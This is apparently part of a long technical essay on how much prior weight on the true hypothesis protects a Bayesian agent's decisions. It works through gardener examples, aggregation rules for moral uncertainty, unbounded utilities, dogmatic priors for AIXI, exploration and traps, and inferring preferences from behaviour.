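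The experiment's designers chose the set and included the danger that the agents would face. They gave the losing Bayesian a prior of 99 to 1 against that danger. If they had left the risky worlds out of the set, the infra-Bayesian agent would have chosen the trapped arm too. A Bayesian also didn't need the right prior to stay safe. The trapped arm is worth 0.7 per pull in a safe world and −9.3 in a risky one, against 0.3 for the other arm, so a Bayesian who knows which arm is which will avoid it if they think the probability of risk is above 4%. A prior of 0.5 would have been good enough. The experiment shows that a well-chosen set can beat a badly wrong prior, but it gives little reason to expect that people will choose sets better than they choose priors.

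### Letting the posterior choose the set

An earlier proposal uses posterior weights to decide which hypotheses to include. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safeguard that blocks an AI system's action when the risk of harm is too high. The safeguard ranks hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. It then judges the action by whichever of the kept hypotheses gives harm the highest probability.

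Let w be the prior weight on the true theory. If α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk of harm never exceeds the safeguard's estimate. This is because, if the true theory generates the evidence, the reciprocal of its posterior weight doesn't rise on average, so the chance that its weight ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. While its weight stays at or above δ × w, it exceeds α, and since the combined weights can't exceed 1, the safeguard keeps the true theory.

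A small weight on the truth does more harm here than in prediction, because the bound depends on the weight w itself rather than its logarithm. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 1/20,000 if the weight is 1/1,000, and below 1/20,000,000 if the weight is one in a million. A smaller α also lets in more theories that may cause false alarms.

Bengio and colleagues tested the safeguard on a ten-armed bandit that explodes, ending the run, if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent started with equal weights on 1,024 theories about the rewards. With α near zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like a safeguard that averages the risk over all the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution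 among the problems still to solve, along with the need for a prior that gives weight to a single theory that is right about everything.

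## Does weight on the truth limit the loss from one decision?

The theorems about prediction hold even when the truth has a tiny weight, because the losses are spread over many forecasts. A gardener who plants once for an absent friend has only one chance to get it right. Demski claims in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the true utility function needs a weight above one half to be guaranteed any influence on the choice, and this applies to single decisions like the gardener's. With less weight, an agent that maximises the mixture may choose the worst option by the true function because it is good enough by the others.

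### Where the one-half threshold comes from

Demski gives no proof, but a short one is available. Suppose every utility function runs from 0 to 1. Let u be the true one, with weight w, and let v be the average of its rivals, weighted by their relative probabilities. The agent picks the option with the highest value of w × u + (1 − w) × v. If A is the option that is truly best and B is the one the agent picks, B's mixture score is at least as high as A's. Rearranging gives

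w × [u(A) − u(B)] ≤ (1 − w) × [v(B) − v(A)]

The bracket on the left is the loss, and the bracket on the right is at most 1. Therefore

loss ≤ (1 − w) / w

With a weight of 0.9 on the truth, the agent loses at most 0.11, and with a weight of 2/3 it loses at most 0.5. With a weight of 1/2, the limit is 1, which is the largest possible loss, so it gives no protection.

No tighter limit holds for every problem. Suppose the friend wants roses, and the gardener's only rival hypothesis is that the friend wants beans. Under each hypothesis, the plant the friend wants scores 1 and the other scores 0. If roses have a weight of 0.49, she plants beans and loses the full score of 1. If roses have a weight of 2/3, a bed of roses has a mixture score of 2/3. A bean bed with a rose border has the same mixture score if it scores 0.5 for a friend who wants roses and 1 for a friend who wants beans. Because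 the two options tie, she may plant the bean bed with the border and lose 0.5, the most the limit allows.

The proof also applies to rival factual hypotheses. In that case, u(A) is the utility of option A if the true hypothesis holds, and v(A) is its average utility if one of the others does. The neighbour who saw one seed sprout had a weight of 0.63 on the packet being sound, so the loss could be at most 0.58. The neighbour bought fresh seed and lost 0.3.

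Hutter's theorem doesn't contradict this. For one decision, the extra loss it allows is at least 2 ln(1/w), which is below 1 only if w is above about 0.61. Its good results for small weights require many decisions.

### Why the division of the remaining weight matters

The argument for a broad prior treats w as the only number that matters because its proof assumes the worst case for v. But in a particular problem, the same w can give complete protection or none.

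Suppose the true hypothesis favours roses and has a weight of 0.4, while six rivals with a weight of 0.1 each favour six different vegetables. Under each hypothesis, the plant it favours scores 1 and the rest score 0. Roses then have a mixture score of 0.4 and each vegetable has 0.1, so the gardener plants roses and loses nothing. If a single rival has the remaining 0.6 instead, she plants that rival's vegetable and loses 1.

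Scattered rivals are harmless here only because no option scores well on several of them. If the gardener can also plant a mixed vegetable plot that scores 0.7 on each of the six rivals and 0 on roses, its mixture score is 0.42, so she chooses it. A longer list of options is more likely to include such a compromise.

She could protect roses by following whichever hypothesis has the highest weight. Philosophers call this rule My Favourite Theory when the hypotheses are moral theories. But Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the rule's recommendation depends on how one counts theories. Someone may be 10% sure of egoism and 90% sure of utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions. Each version then has only 9%, so the rule requires them to follow egoism, even if its recommendation is wrong according to all ten versions of utilitarianism.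 The mixture doesn't have this fault, since ten hypotheses that agree count exactly as much as one with their combined weight.

### How much overlap is needed

Demski's hope that shared evidence will protect the true function depends on how much its rivals "overlap" with it. Demski suggests defining overlap formally but leaves the task to others. One definition follows from the inequality already derived. Let d be the most by which the rivals, averaged together, prefer any option to the one that is truly best. Then

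loss ≤ d × (1 − w) / w

For roses against six scattered vegetables, d is 1/6 and the limit is 0.25. Every other plant would lose 1, which is above the limit, so the gardener must choose roses. The mixed plot raises d to 0.7 and the limit to 1.05, which is too high to rule out any plant.

| Weight on the truth | Limit if d = 1 | Limit if d = 0.1 | Limit if d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
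| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | none | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | none | none | 0.99 |

By this measure, a small weight on the truth keeps the loss low only if agreement is almost complete. To keep the loss below 0.1, d must be no more than about 0.011 if the weight is 0.1, and no more than 0.0001 if the weight is 0.001.

Shared evidence can do better than the table suggests when it makes the rivals resemble the truth. Suppose that for both the chosen option and the truly best one, each rival's score is within ε of the true score. The rivals can then prefer the chosen option by at most 2ε minus the loss itself. Putting this in place of d and solving for the loss gives

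loss ≤ 2ε × (1 − w)

If ε is 0.05, the gardener loses less than 0.1 however small the weight w on the truth is, because the hypotheses are so similar.

She can expect this resemblance for plants the friend has commented on, but not for a design the friend has never seen, as with Demski's familiar and unfamiliar plans. Suppose the best familiar bed scores 0.8 on every hypothesis, and a novel design scores 1 on every rival hypothesis and 0 on the true one. She will choose the novel design if the true hypothesis has a weight below 0.2. The threshold is below one half because the familiar bed is a good alternative, but a broad prior may well give the truth less than 0.2.

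Evidence can also make the rivals more similar to each other than to the truth. If the friend grew beans every year only because the shop sold nothing else, the hypotheses that best fit those years will all favour beans. Together, they then have the same effect as the single rival with a weight of 0.6.

In the comments, Demski gives an example with no overlap, in which an AI system gives equal weight to a utility function that counts paperclips and one that counts staples. The system could make objects that serve as both. If each needs 2.5 times as much metal as a paperclip or a staple, making only these objects would achieve 40% of the maximum under each hypothesis. Making only paperclips would achieve 100% under one and nothing under the other, an average of 50%, so the system gambles on one of the two. It would make the combined object only if that needed less than twice the metal.

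A commenter thought the prospects were better when the uncertainty is about causes. Suppose the hypotheses are different measures of the friend's happiness, and most of them rise when the friend really is happier. Making the friend happier then scores well on most of them, while gaming one measure does little to raise the others. Here d is small because the truly best option also scores well under the rival hypotheses. Armstrong's fragile-value model has a similar effect because nearly every hypothesis in it penalises neglect.

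### Other ways to combine the hypotheses

When an agent maximises the mixture, a gain on one hypothesis can always make up for a loss on another. Some rules restrict this trade-off, and they protect well against loss on the true hypothesis if some option is safe, meaning it scores at least m on every hypothesis.

In Demski's weighted product, each hypothesis's weight is the exponent of its score. The post doesn't calculate how much protection this gives, but we can derive it. If a safe option scores at least m under every hypothesis, its product is at least m. The rule chooses the option with the highest product, so the chosen option's product is also at least m. The rival hypotheses contribute factors of at most 1, so the chosen option's score under the true hypothesis, raised to that hypothesis's weight w, must be at least m. That score is therefore at least m^(1/w). Maximin, applied to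 utility functions, guarantees m whatever the weight. A safe option also improves the guarantee for the ordinary mixture, or weighted sum, to 1 − (1 − m)/w when that is above zero.

| Safe option's lowest score, m | Weight on the truth | Weighted sum | Weighted product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

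The product never guarantees less than the sum, but for a small weight and a mediocre safe option it guarantees almost nothing.

Maximin ignores the weights. It prefers an option that scores 0.5 on every hypothesis to one that scores 0.49 on a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million and 1 on all the others. A broader prior also makes a safe option harder to find. If the hypotheses include both a utility function u and its reverse, 1 − u, no option can score above 0.5 on both.

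The drawbacks of the product are less obvious. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) studies it as a bargain between moral theories. In bargaining theory it is the asymmetric Nash solution, which measures each party's score from a "disagreement point", the result if the parties reach no agreement. Moral theories don't negotiate, so nobody can observe that result. One could use as the disagreement point the worst available score on each theory, the result of doing nothing, or the average result of letting a randomly chosen theory decide.

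Moving this zero point can reverse a decision. Suppose a theory with a weight of 99% scores two options 1 and 0.995, while a theory with a weight of 1% scores them 0.1 and 1. The product favours the second option, because its score under the first theory is only half a percent lower. Measuring the first theory's scores from 0.99 instead of 0 changes them to 0.01 and 0.005, and the product then favours the first option.

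The product also depends on which decisions one considers together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, someone has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to the homeless or to preventing human extinction. She gives equal weight to two theories. The scores by the first and second theory are:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to prevent extinction | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
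| Give to the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If she takes the decisions separately, with the worse result of each pair as the zero point, she maximizes the product by tossing a coin for each, and her expected score is 0 by both theories. If she takes them together, she maximizes it by letting two die and giving to prevent extinction, which scores 9 by both. Maximizing the weighted sum leads to that combination either way.

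Finally, the product penalizes risk between theories but not within them. For a donor torn between two charities whose benefits grow in proportion to the money they receive, the product is highest when the money is divided according to the weights. But a lottery that gives everything to one charity, with the same weights as probabilities, scores equally well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would accept the lottery. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of the weighted sum is better.

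Demski observes that a weight in the mixture sets a rate of exchange between utility functions, not a share of the resources for each. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the opposite idea, that x% of the resources should be used according to a theory with a weight of x%. This works for independent charities, but many choices can't be divided, and divided efforts can cancel out. A donor who gives equal weight to a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer would fund both fertility treatment and contraception, with no net effect. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should buy malaria nets, which are better than nothing under both theories, so they develop a bargaining rule to replace the fixed division.

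The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its weight. Newberry and Ord note that if the option with the most votes wins, a theory with more than half of the delegates decides every outcome. They prefer to let the delegates negotiate and then vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The delegates of a theory with a weight of 0.1 can then secure at least a 10% chance of its favourite option, so the other delegates have a reason to offer them a compromise. Newberry and Ord would have the delegates bargain as if this lottery were real, but the option with the most votes would actually win. This prevents an absurd option from winning by chance, but it also removes the guaranteed 10% chance when the delegates find no compromise.

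The parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. With three equal groups of delegates, two thirds may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

### Putting utility functions on one scale

The one-half threshold assumes that every utility function runs from 0 to 1. This assumption is substantial because multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the preferences it describes but gives it ten times the influence on the mixture. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.1 then counts as much as one with a weight of 0.53 would on the original scale.

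Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who may give money to a malaria charity or to family. An impartial theory, with a weight of 0.4, gives the charity a score of 1,000 and family a score of 10. A family-centred theory, with a weight of 0.6, gives the charity 40 and family 60. The charity has the higher weighted total, 424 to 40. Dividing the first theory's scores by 100 leaves its preferences unchanged, but family then has the higher total, about 36 to 28.

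This problem usually doesn't arise when the uncertainty is about facts. The gardener values a good harvest the same whether the packet is sound or stale, and as Kaczmarek and colleagues note, a gambler can measure every outcome at a casino table in dollars. Rival theories of value may not share a unit like this.

In general, if the rivals' scores range R times as widely as the true function's, the true function needs a weight above R/(1 + R) to guarantee any protection. That threshold is one half when R is 1, 0.91 when R is 10, and 0.999 when R is 1,000. How much weight is good enough therefore depends on a choice of scale, which the weights do not determine.

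*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* looks for a scale that gives equally probable theories an "equal say". Setting every theory's worst option to 0 and best to 1 penalises theories with a few extreme scores. Suppose one theory scores half of 100 options near 0 and half near 1, while another scores 99 of them near 1 and the last, an atrocity, at 0. The second theory has almost no influence on everyday choices that don't involve the atrocity. The paper favours variance normalisation, which rescales each theory's scores so that all have the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In this example, that makes the second theory's range about five times the first's. The second theory then needs a weight of only about a sixth to have some protection against the first, while the first needs about five sixths to have the same protection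 against the second.

Normalising in this way also prevents some improbable theories from determining what someone should do. The paper considers someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but gives 0.0001% credence to the view that lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If a life has the same value under both theories, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

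The variance depends on which options the calculation includes. If it includes only those available in the present decision, the advice can be cyclic across decisions, favoring A over B, B over C, and C over A. The paper therefore includes every option a person might ever face, weighted by how likely the person originally thought they were to face it. This means the person needs a second prior, over options, to combine utility functions.

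Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, criticises both versions. To illustrate the objection to the first, suppose someone gives equal weight to two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise one of them to 0.6. Whichever theory the argument supports, the reader will then choose between a safe option that scores 4 by both theories and a risky one that scores 5 by the favoured theory and 1 by the other. With only two options, variance normalisation treats the stakes as equal for both theories, so the reader follows the favoured theory and takes the risky option. By either theory, this policy has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is worse than the 4 from always choosing the safe option. Against the second version, Gustafsson objects that a person's original expectations about their options should not affect what they ought to do now.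 He offers no better scale, because he also finds the known ways of directly comparing theories arbitrary.

Makins suggests asking how much a person would desire each option if a given theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. All the scores then come from one person's desires. This might suit someone acting on their own conscience, but the gardener is trying to serve her friend's wishes, which is different from acting on how strongly she would care about each of them.

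### When the stakes have no limit

If R can grow without limit, no weight below 1 on the truth guarantees a limit on the loss. Pascal's mugging is the best-known illustration. A stranger asks for a small sum and promises to save 10^30 lives in return. If the chance that this is true is even 1 in 10^20, the expected benefit is ten billion lives. Someone who values every life equally should pay, and if they find the promise too improbable, the stranger can name a larger number. *Against Expected Utility* argues that an agent maximising expected utility would keep accepting such offers until it ran out of resources.

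With a sufficiently broad prior, an agent whose utility function is unbounded can't calculate what to do. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers priors that give some weight to every computable hypothesis that fits the evidence, with the weights no smaller than some positive computable function. He proves that, for a computable utility function, expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded.

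The proof uses B(n), the largest number produced by any of the first n programs in a list of all programs. B(n) grows faster than any computable function. For each n, there is a hypothesis under which the agent's action leads to a utility of at least B(n) in absolute value. The weights of these hypotheses shrink no faster than some computable function, so infinitely many of them contribute at least 1 in absolute value to the expected utility, and the sum doesn't converge. More evidence doesn't help, because hypotheses of this kind remain whatever the agent has seen.

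Solomonoff's universal prior is broad enough for the result to apply, so the breadth that helps with prediction can make decisions impossible. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly. If such an agent's utility depends only on what it perceives, is computable and has no upper or lower bound, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. One remedy is to give up some breadth by excluding some computable hypotheses. De Blanc considers a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest solution.

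The game theorist Robert Aumann argued for bounded utilities on other grounds. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises his argument, if utilities were unbounded, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would be so good that one should give up a long and happy life for that chance, even though the likely result would be something terrible.

Bounds have a drawback too. *Against Expected Utility* describes a utility function that levels off at around 1,000 lives saved. Saving 2,000 people is then hardly better than saving 1,000, so the agent would choose to save 1,000 for certain over a 99% chance of saving 2,000. One commenter replied that this shows only that the bound was too low. A higher bound would avoid the problem at this scale, but it would also give improbable hypotheses with high stakes more influence.

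The post proposes maximising median utility instead, which ignores small chances of huge payoffs. If the agent takes the median across hypotheses, the one-half threshold returns in a sharper form. An agent that gives the truth more than half the weight loses nothing, because the median score of every option is then its true score. When the truth has less than half the weight, rival hypotheses can determine the median entirely.

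*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps utilities unbounded and uses hyperreal numbers to compare gambles whose ordinary expected values are infinite. The hyperreals include infinite quantities of different sizes. For example, the St Petersburg game pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The method gives this game an infinite value, but a smaller one than it gives any positive chance of a prize worth ω, a standard infinite number. The agent can then compare its options, but a hypothesis that predicts such a prize will take priority over every hypothesis with only finite prizes, however little weight it has.

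## Can later evidence correct a poor prior?

A gardener who gives the truth a weight of 1/1,000 can lose everything in a single decision, but the theorems about prediction show that losses from the same weight stay small over a long run, because evidence raises the weight on the truth between decisions. The limit on the loss from one decision, (1 − w)/w, equals the odds against the truth. If the packet is sound, each sprout on the damp paper divides those odds by four, and each failure multiplies them by four. The limit falls to 0.98 once the gardener has seen five more sprouts than failures, to 0.24 with six more, and to 0.015 with eight more.

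Later evidence can correct a poor prior only if the prior gives the truth some probability, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is enough for Bayesian predictions to converge to the truth, even in a world that keeps changing. For good decisions, the evidence must also distinguish the truth from rival hypotheses and arrive while there are still decisions to make, and early mistakes must not be permanent.

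### Evidence that nobody gathers

A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained, whatever the forecast was, but someone who acts sees only the results of the actions she takes. Suppose the gardener has inherited a shed full of seed packets from one old batch and can't test a few seeds first. If she sows a bed from the batch, she will learn for certain from the harvest whether the whole batch is sound, but if she buys fresh seed, she will learn nothing about the old batch. As before, sowing scores 1 if the batch is sound and 0 if it isn't, and buying scores 0.7.

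With T years of gardening ahead, if her weight on "sound" is above 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3T), she should sow once, then keep sowing if the batch proves sound and buy if it doesn't. That threshold is 0.7 for a single year, 0.19 for ten years and 0.023 for a hundred. A smaller weight is good enough when she has more years left, because she can use what she learns for longer. But with a weight of 0.1 and ten years left, she will buy every year. If the batch is sound, she loses 0.3 a year and never sees evidence that would change her mind. If her neighbour had sown from the same batch, she could have learned whether it was sound from the neighbour's results.

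A long life doesn't help someone who cares much less about later years. If the gardener values each year 10% less than the one before, her threshold is 0.19 even if she gardens forever. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist, proved that every Bayesian agent has a similar problem if its hypotheses include all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that such an agent may decide that its current strategy is good enough and stop exploring, so it will miss better rewards that become available later. Whatever weights the agent starts with, there is an environment in which its expected future rewards eventually stay half of the full scale below the best achievable.

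### The dogmatic prior

A prior can give every computable environment some weight and still prevent an agent from learning anything useful. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had proposed. AIXI has a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. An environment is a rule that determines how likely each observation and reward is after each series of actions. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the value of a policy is its expected average reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

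To construct the prior, pick any policy π that a computer can follow, however foolish. Let ξ be the mixture under an ordinary universal prior. Then define a new environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. (The weights add up to less than 1, which is allowed here because only their ratio matters.) Since ξ gives every computable environment some weight, so does ξ′.

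As long as the agent follows π, everything it sees has the same probability under ν and ξ. By Bayes' rule, their relative weights therefore stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ, or about 0.91 and 0.09 if ε is 0.1. Deviating earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the agent values it at no more than about 0.09. Following π has the same value under both. The agent will therefore keep to π whenever it expects π to earn more than 0.1, even if another policy would earn nearly 1, and it will never test whether deviating is punished.

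Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. The agent will stay with π and earn 1/3 per bit on average, although it could earn 1/2 by tossing a coin. An agent choosing between slot machines can likewise get stuck on a poor one. In both cases the agent learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately, so its forecasting record gives it no reason to doubt its prior.

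The same change to the prior would hardly matter in pure prediction. Replacing ξ with ξ′ divides the weight of each environment by at most 20, which raises the ln(1/w) bound by at most ln 20, or about 3. More generally, changing the machine that defines a universal prior adds only a constant to a forecaster's bound. Leike and Hutter show that no such result holds for AIXI. An agent that uses one universal prior can do almost as badly as any agent could when judged by another.

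The mixture's breadth also makes another of its guarantees worthless. In prediction, no alternative does at least as well as the mixture under every hypothesis and better under some. AIXI has the same guarantee among policies, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy has it too. For any two different policies, some computable environment gives full rewards to the first and none to the second from the point where their actions first differ.

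A less contrived prior that gives the agent much weaker fears can have the same effect. An agent that expects 0.7 from its present policy won't try anything else if it thinks the chance of permanent ruin is above 30%. Requiring a short translator between the prior's machine and a standard one wouldn't exclude all dogmatic priors. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, the translator needs little more than a description of π, so a prior that is dogmatic about a simple policy, such as doing nothing, could still meet the requirement.

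There are exceptions. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at predicting sequences, because no threat about the future can deter it. A Bayesian agent also learns to act well if its hypotheses include only worlds in which it can always return to any situation, and if it looks further ahead as time passes. Testing an alternative then takes up a shrinking share of the future it cares about.

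### Exploring on purpose

A common fix is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward would justify. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and acts for a while as if it were true, then updates and draws again. With a weight of 0.1 on "sound", the gardener would sow from the shed about one year in ten until she learned the truth. An agent with the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.1 would draw from ξ, which lacks the added threat, about one time in eleven, and would probably soon deviate from π.

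*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that if the true environment is in the class, the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. The thesis's intuition is that hypotheses that overestimate value lose weight because the agent acts on them and gets less than they predicted. Hypotheses that underestimate value may survive while the agent acts on them, but they lose weight whenever it draws a better hypothesis and gets more than they predicted.

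Exploration involves some loss, and it can be slow when the prior gives the truth little weight. If the batch is sound, the gardener loses 0.3 for every year before she first sows from it. Her expected total loss is 2.7 with a weight of 0.1 and about 30 with a weight of 0.01. This loss grows roughly as 1/w, where w is the weight, much faster than the logarithm in the theorems about prediction.

Exploring can also be a waste. In an example from the thesis, one slot machine always pays 0.99, and one of 100 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 100 plays, Thompson sampling earns about 50 less than it would by always playing the best machine, because it spends many plays looking for it. A Bayesian who maximises expected reward stays with the first machine and earns only 1 less than the best possible total.

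The greater danger is a trap, a situation that the agent can enter but never leave. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whichever door it picks, it loses everything under one hypothesis, and evidence arrives only after the choice. In the trap bandit experiment, too, the better arm gave almost no warning before the first catastrophe.

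An agent that is sure to eventually find the best policy has to test every alternative, including the traps, because any of them might lead to something valuable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that such an agent causes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either to happen or to become inaccessible, unless it can expect nearly perfect rewards forever. An agent in a trap may even count as optimal, because none of its available actions is better than the others.

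If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, and the way it discounts future rewards meets some technical conditions, then asymptotic optimality ensures that its average regret per decision shrinks to zero. But an agent can't find out by trial and error whether its mistakes are recoverable without risking one that isn't. If it avoids an action for fear of disaster, it gets no evidence about whether the fear was justified. The prior therefore has to be good enough about irreversible mistakes from the start, unless the agent can learn about them from someone else's experience.

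### When there are only a few decisions

Even without traps, an agent may not have long enough to learn. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves. A prior that puts even a tiny weight on the visitor's real tastes would be enough over a very long run, but over ten recommendations it matters how close the whole prior is to the right one.

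In this setting, a prior can be objectively right. If 40% of the packets at a seed swap are sound, then 0.4 is the correct prior for a packet picked at random, whatever anyone believes. In the same way, the mix of tastes among a site's visitors is a fact about them. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that each new case comes from such a true prior, and they ask how much Thompson sampling loses by using a wrong one. They prove that the expected total reward over one case changes by at most

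2H² × (total variation distance) × B

H, the horizon, is the number of decisions in the case. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the two priors' probabilities for any one event. For a packet from the seed swap, a prior of 0.5 is 0.1 away from the right one. B is the reward range, the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst options.

| Decisions, H | Distance | Limit on the total loss if B = 1 | Limit per decision |
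|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.2 |

The number of decisions, H, is squared in the bound because it affects both the probability that the wrong prior changes a choice and the possible loss if it does. At each decision, the two posteriors differ on average by at most twice the distance between the priors, and so do the agent's chances of choosing each option. Over H decisions, the probability that the wrong prior changes anything is at most 2H times the distance. If it does, the agent can lose up to B on each of the H decisions. With ten decisions, that is at most a 2% chance of losing up to 10.

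At a distance of 0.001, the limit reaches the largest possible loss after 500 decisions, so it is uninformative beyond that point. The limit grows this quickly partly because the proof doesn't account for the agent's ability to recover from an early mistake. But Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the limit. In these examples there are far more options than decisions, so the agent can't try them all even over a long horizon.

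The bound also applies to other methods that choose by drawing a fixed number of samples from the posterior, though it grows with that number. It can't hold for every method, because a rule that always picks one particular option if the prior gives it any chance of being best would change its behaviour completely after a tiny change in the prior.

Someone who handles many cases can learn the true prior from the earlier ones. In one setting that Simchowitz and colleagues analyse, the number of cases that guarantees a given accuracy in the estimated prior grows with the square of the number of options, and it quadruples when the allowed error is halved. They also simulated cases with six options and ten decisions each, where the rewards of some options were strongly correlated. After 5,000 exploratory cases, a learner that estimated the correlations did about as well as one with the correct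 prior. The performance of a learner that estimated only the average rewards levelled off much lower.

Demski thought it was unrealistic to assume that the true utility function comes from a known distribution. The assumption may be reasonable for visitors to a website, as long as the site can tell what each visitor liked. It is harder to apply to the values of humanity as a whole, because there is only one case to learn from.

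### What behaviour reveals about values

All of this assumes that the agent can observe its rewards. The gardener who plants for an absent friend has to infer the friend's preferences from the friend's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine those preferences, even if she knew what the friend would do in every possible situation.

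They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the person if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces the person's behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the pair compatible, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

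The friend may plant beans every year because they want beans and plan well, because they hate beans and plan as badly as possible, or out of habit, wanting nothing in particular. All three explanations predict the same planting. Suppose the gardener gives a weight of 0.9 to "wants beans and plans well" and 0.1 to "wants roses and always gets it wrong". After fifty years of beans, her weights will still be 0.9 and 0.1. As with the dogmatic prior, the hypotheses make the same predictions about everything she sees, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights.

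Evidence cannot favour either of two hypotheses that make identical predictions. In physics this is harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, and either theory would serve equally well for making predictions. But when two such hypotheses are about values, it matters a great deal which of them an AI system maximises.

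Everything the person does is compatible with any reward function R and with its reverse, −R. Whatever an agent does, its losses under R and −R add up to the difference between the best and worst results under R, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. No policy can therefore guarantee a loss below half of the worst possible one.

A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't help. Any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. Some absurd pairs are barely more complex than that description, such as the one in which the person is perfectly rational and values doing precisely what they do. A sensible pair needs extra information to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it, and they point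 out that human judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. If they are right, a prior with weights of 2^−K gives more weight to the absurd pairs. It also gives similar weights to a sensible pair and its exact reverse, in which the person wants the opposite and plans against getting it. If those weights are equal, the two reward functions cancel out in the mixture, so the sensible one has no influence.

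Asking the friend doesn't avoid the problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. The answer is evidence about what the friend wants only if the gardener assumes the friend is reasonably honest and self-aware.

### Assumptions that make behaviour informative

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers values from behaviour needs what they call normative assumptions, which specify what counts as roughly rational or which desires are likely. They don't consider this hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

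The most common assumption in practice is noisy rationality, under which people make random mistakes but choose an option more often the more they value it. In the standard version, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its value. If the friend picks beans over roses nine times out of ten, beans must be worth about 2.2 units (ln 9) more. This works when mistakes are random. If the friend always grabs whatever is nearest the till, anyone using this model will mistake the effect of the shop's layout for the friend's taste, and more data will only make them more confident.

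Researchers can also model particular biases and infer them together with the preferences, as Owain Evans and colleagues did with short-sighted planning. The result then depends on which behaviour the model is allowed to treat as a mistake. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning but would rather not need it. A system that can treat drinking the coffee as a mistake might also treat avoiding heroin as a mistake, since people who try heroin then act as though they want it.

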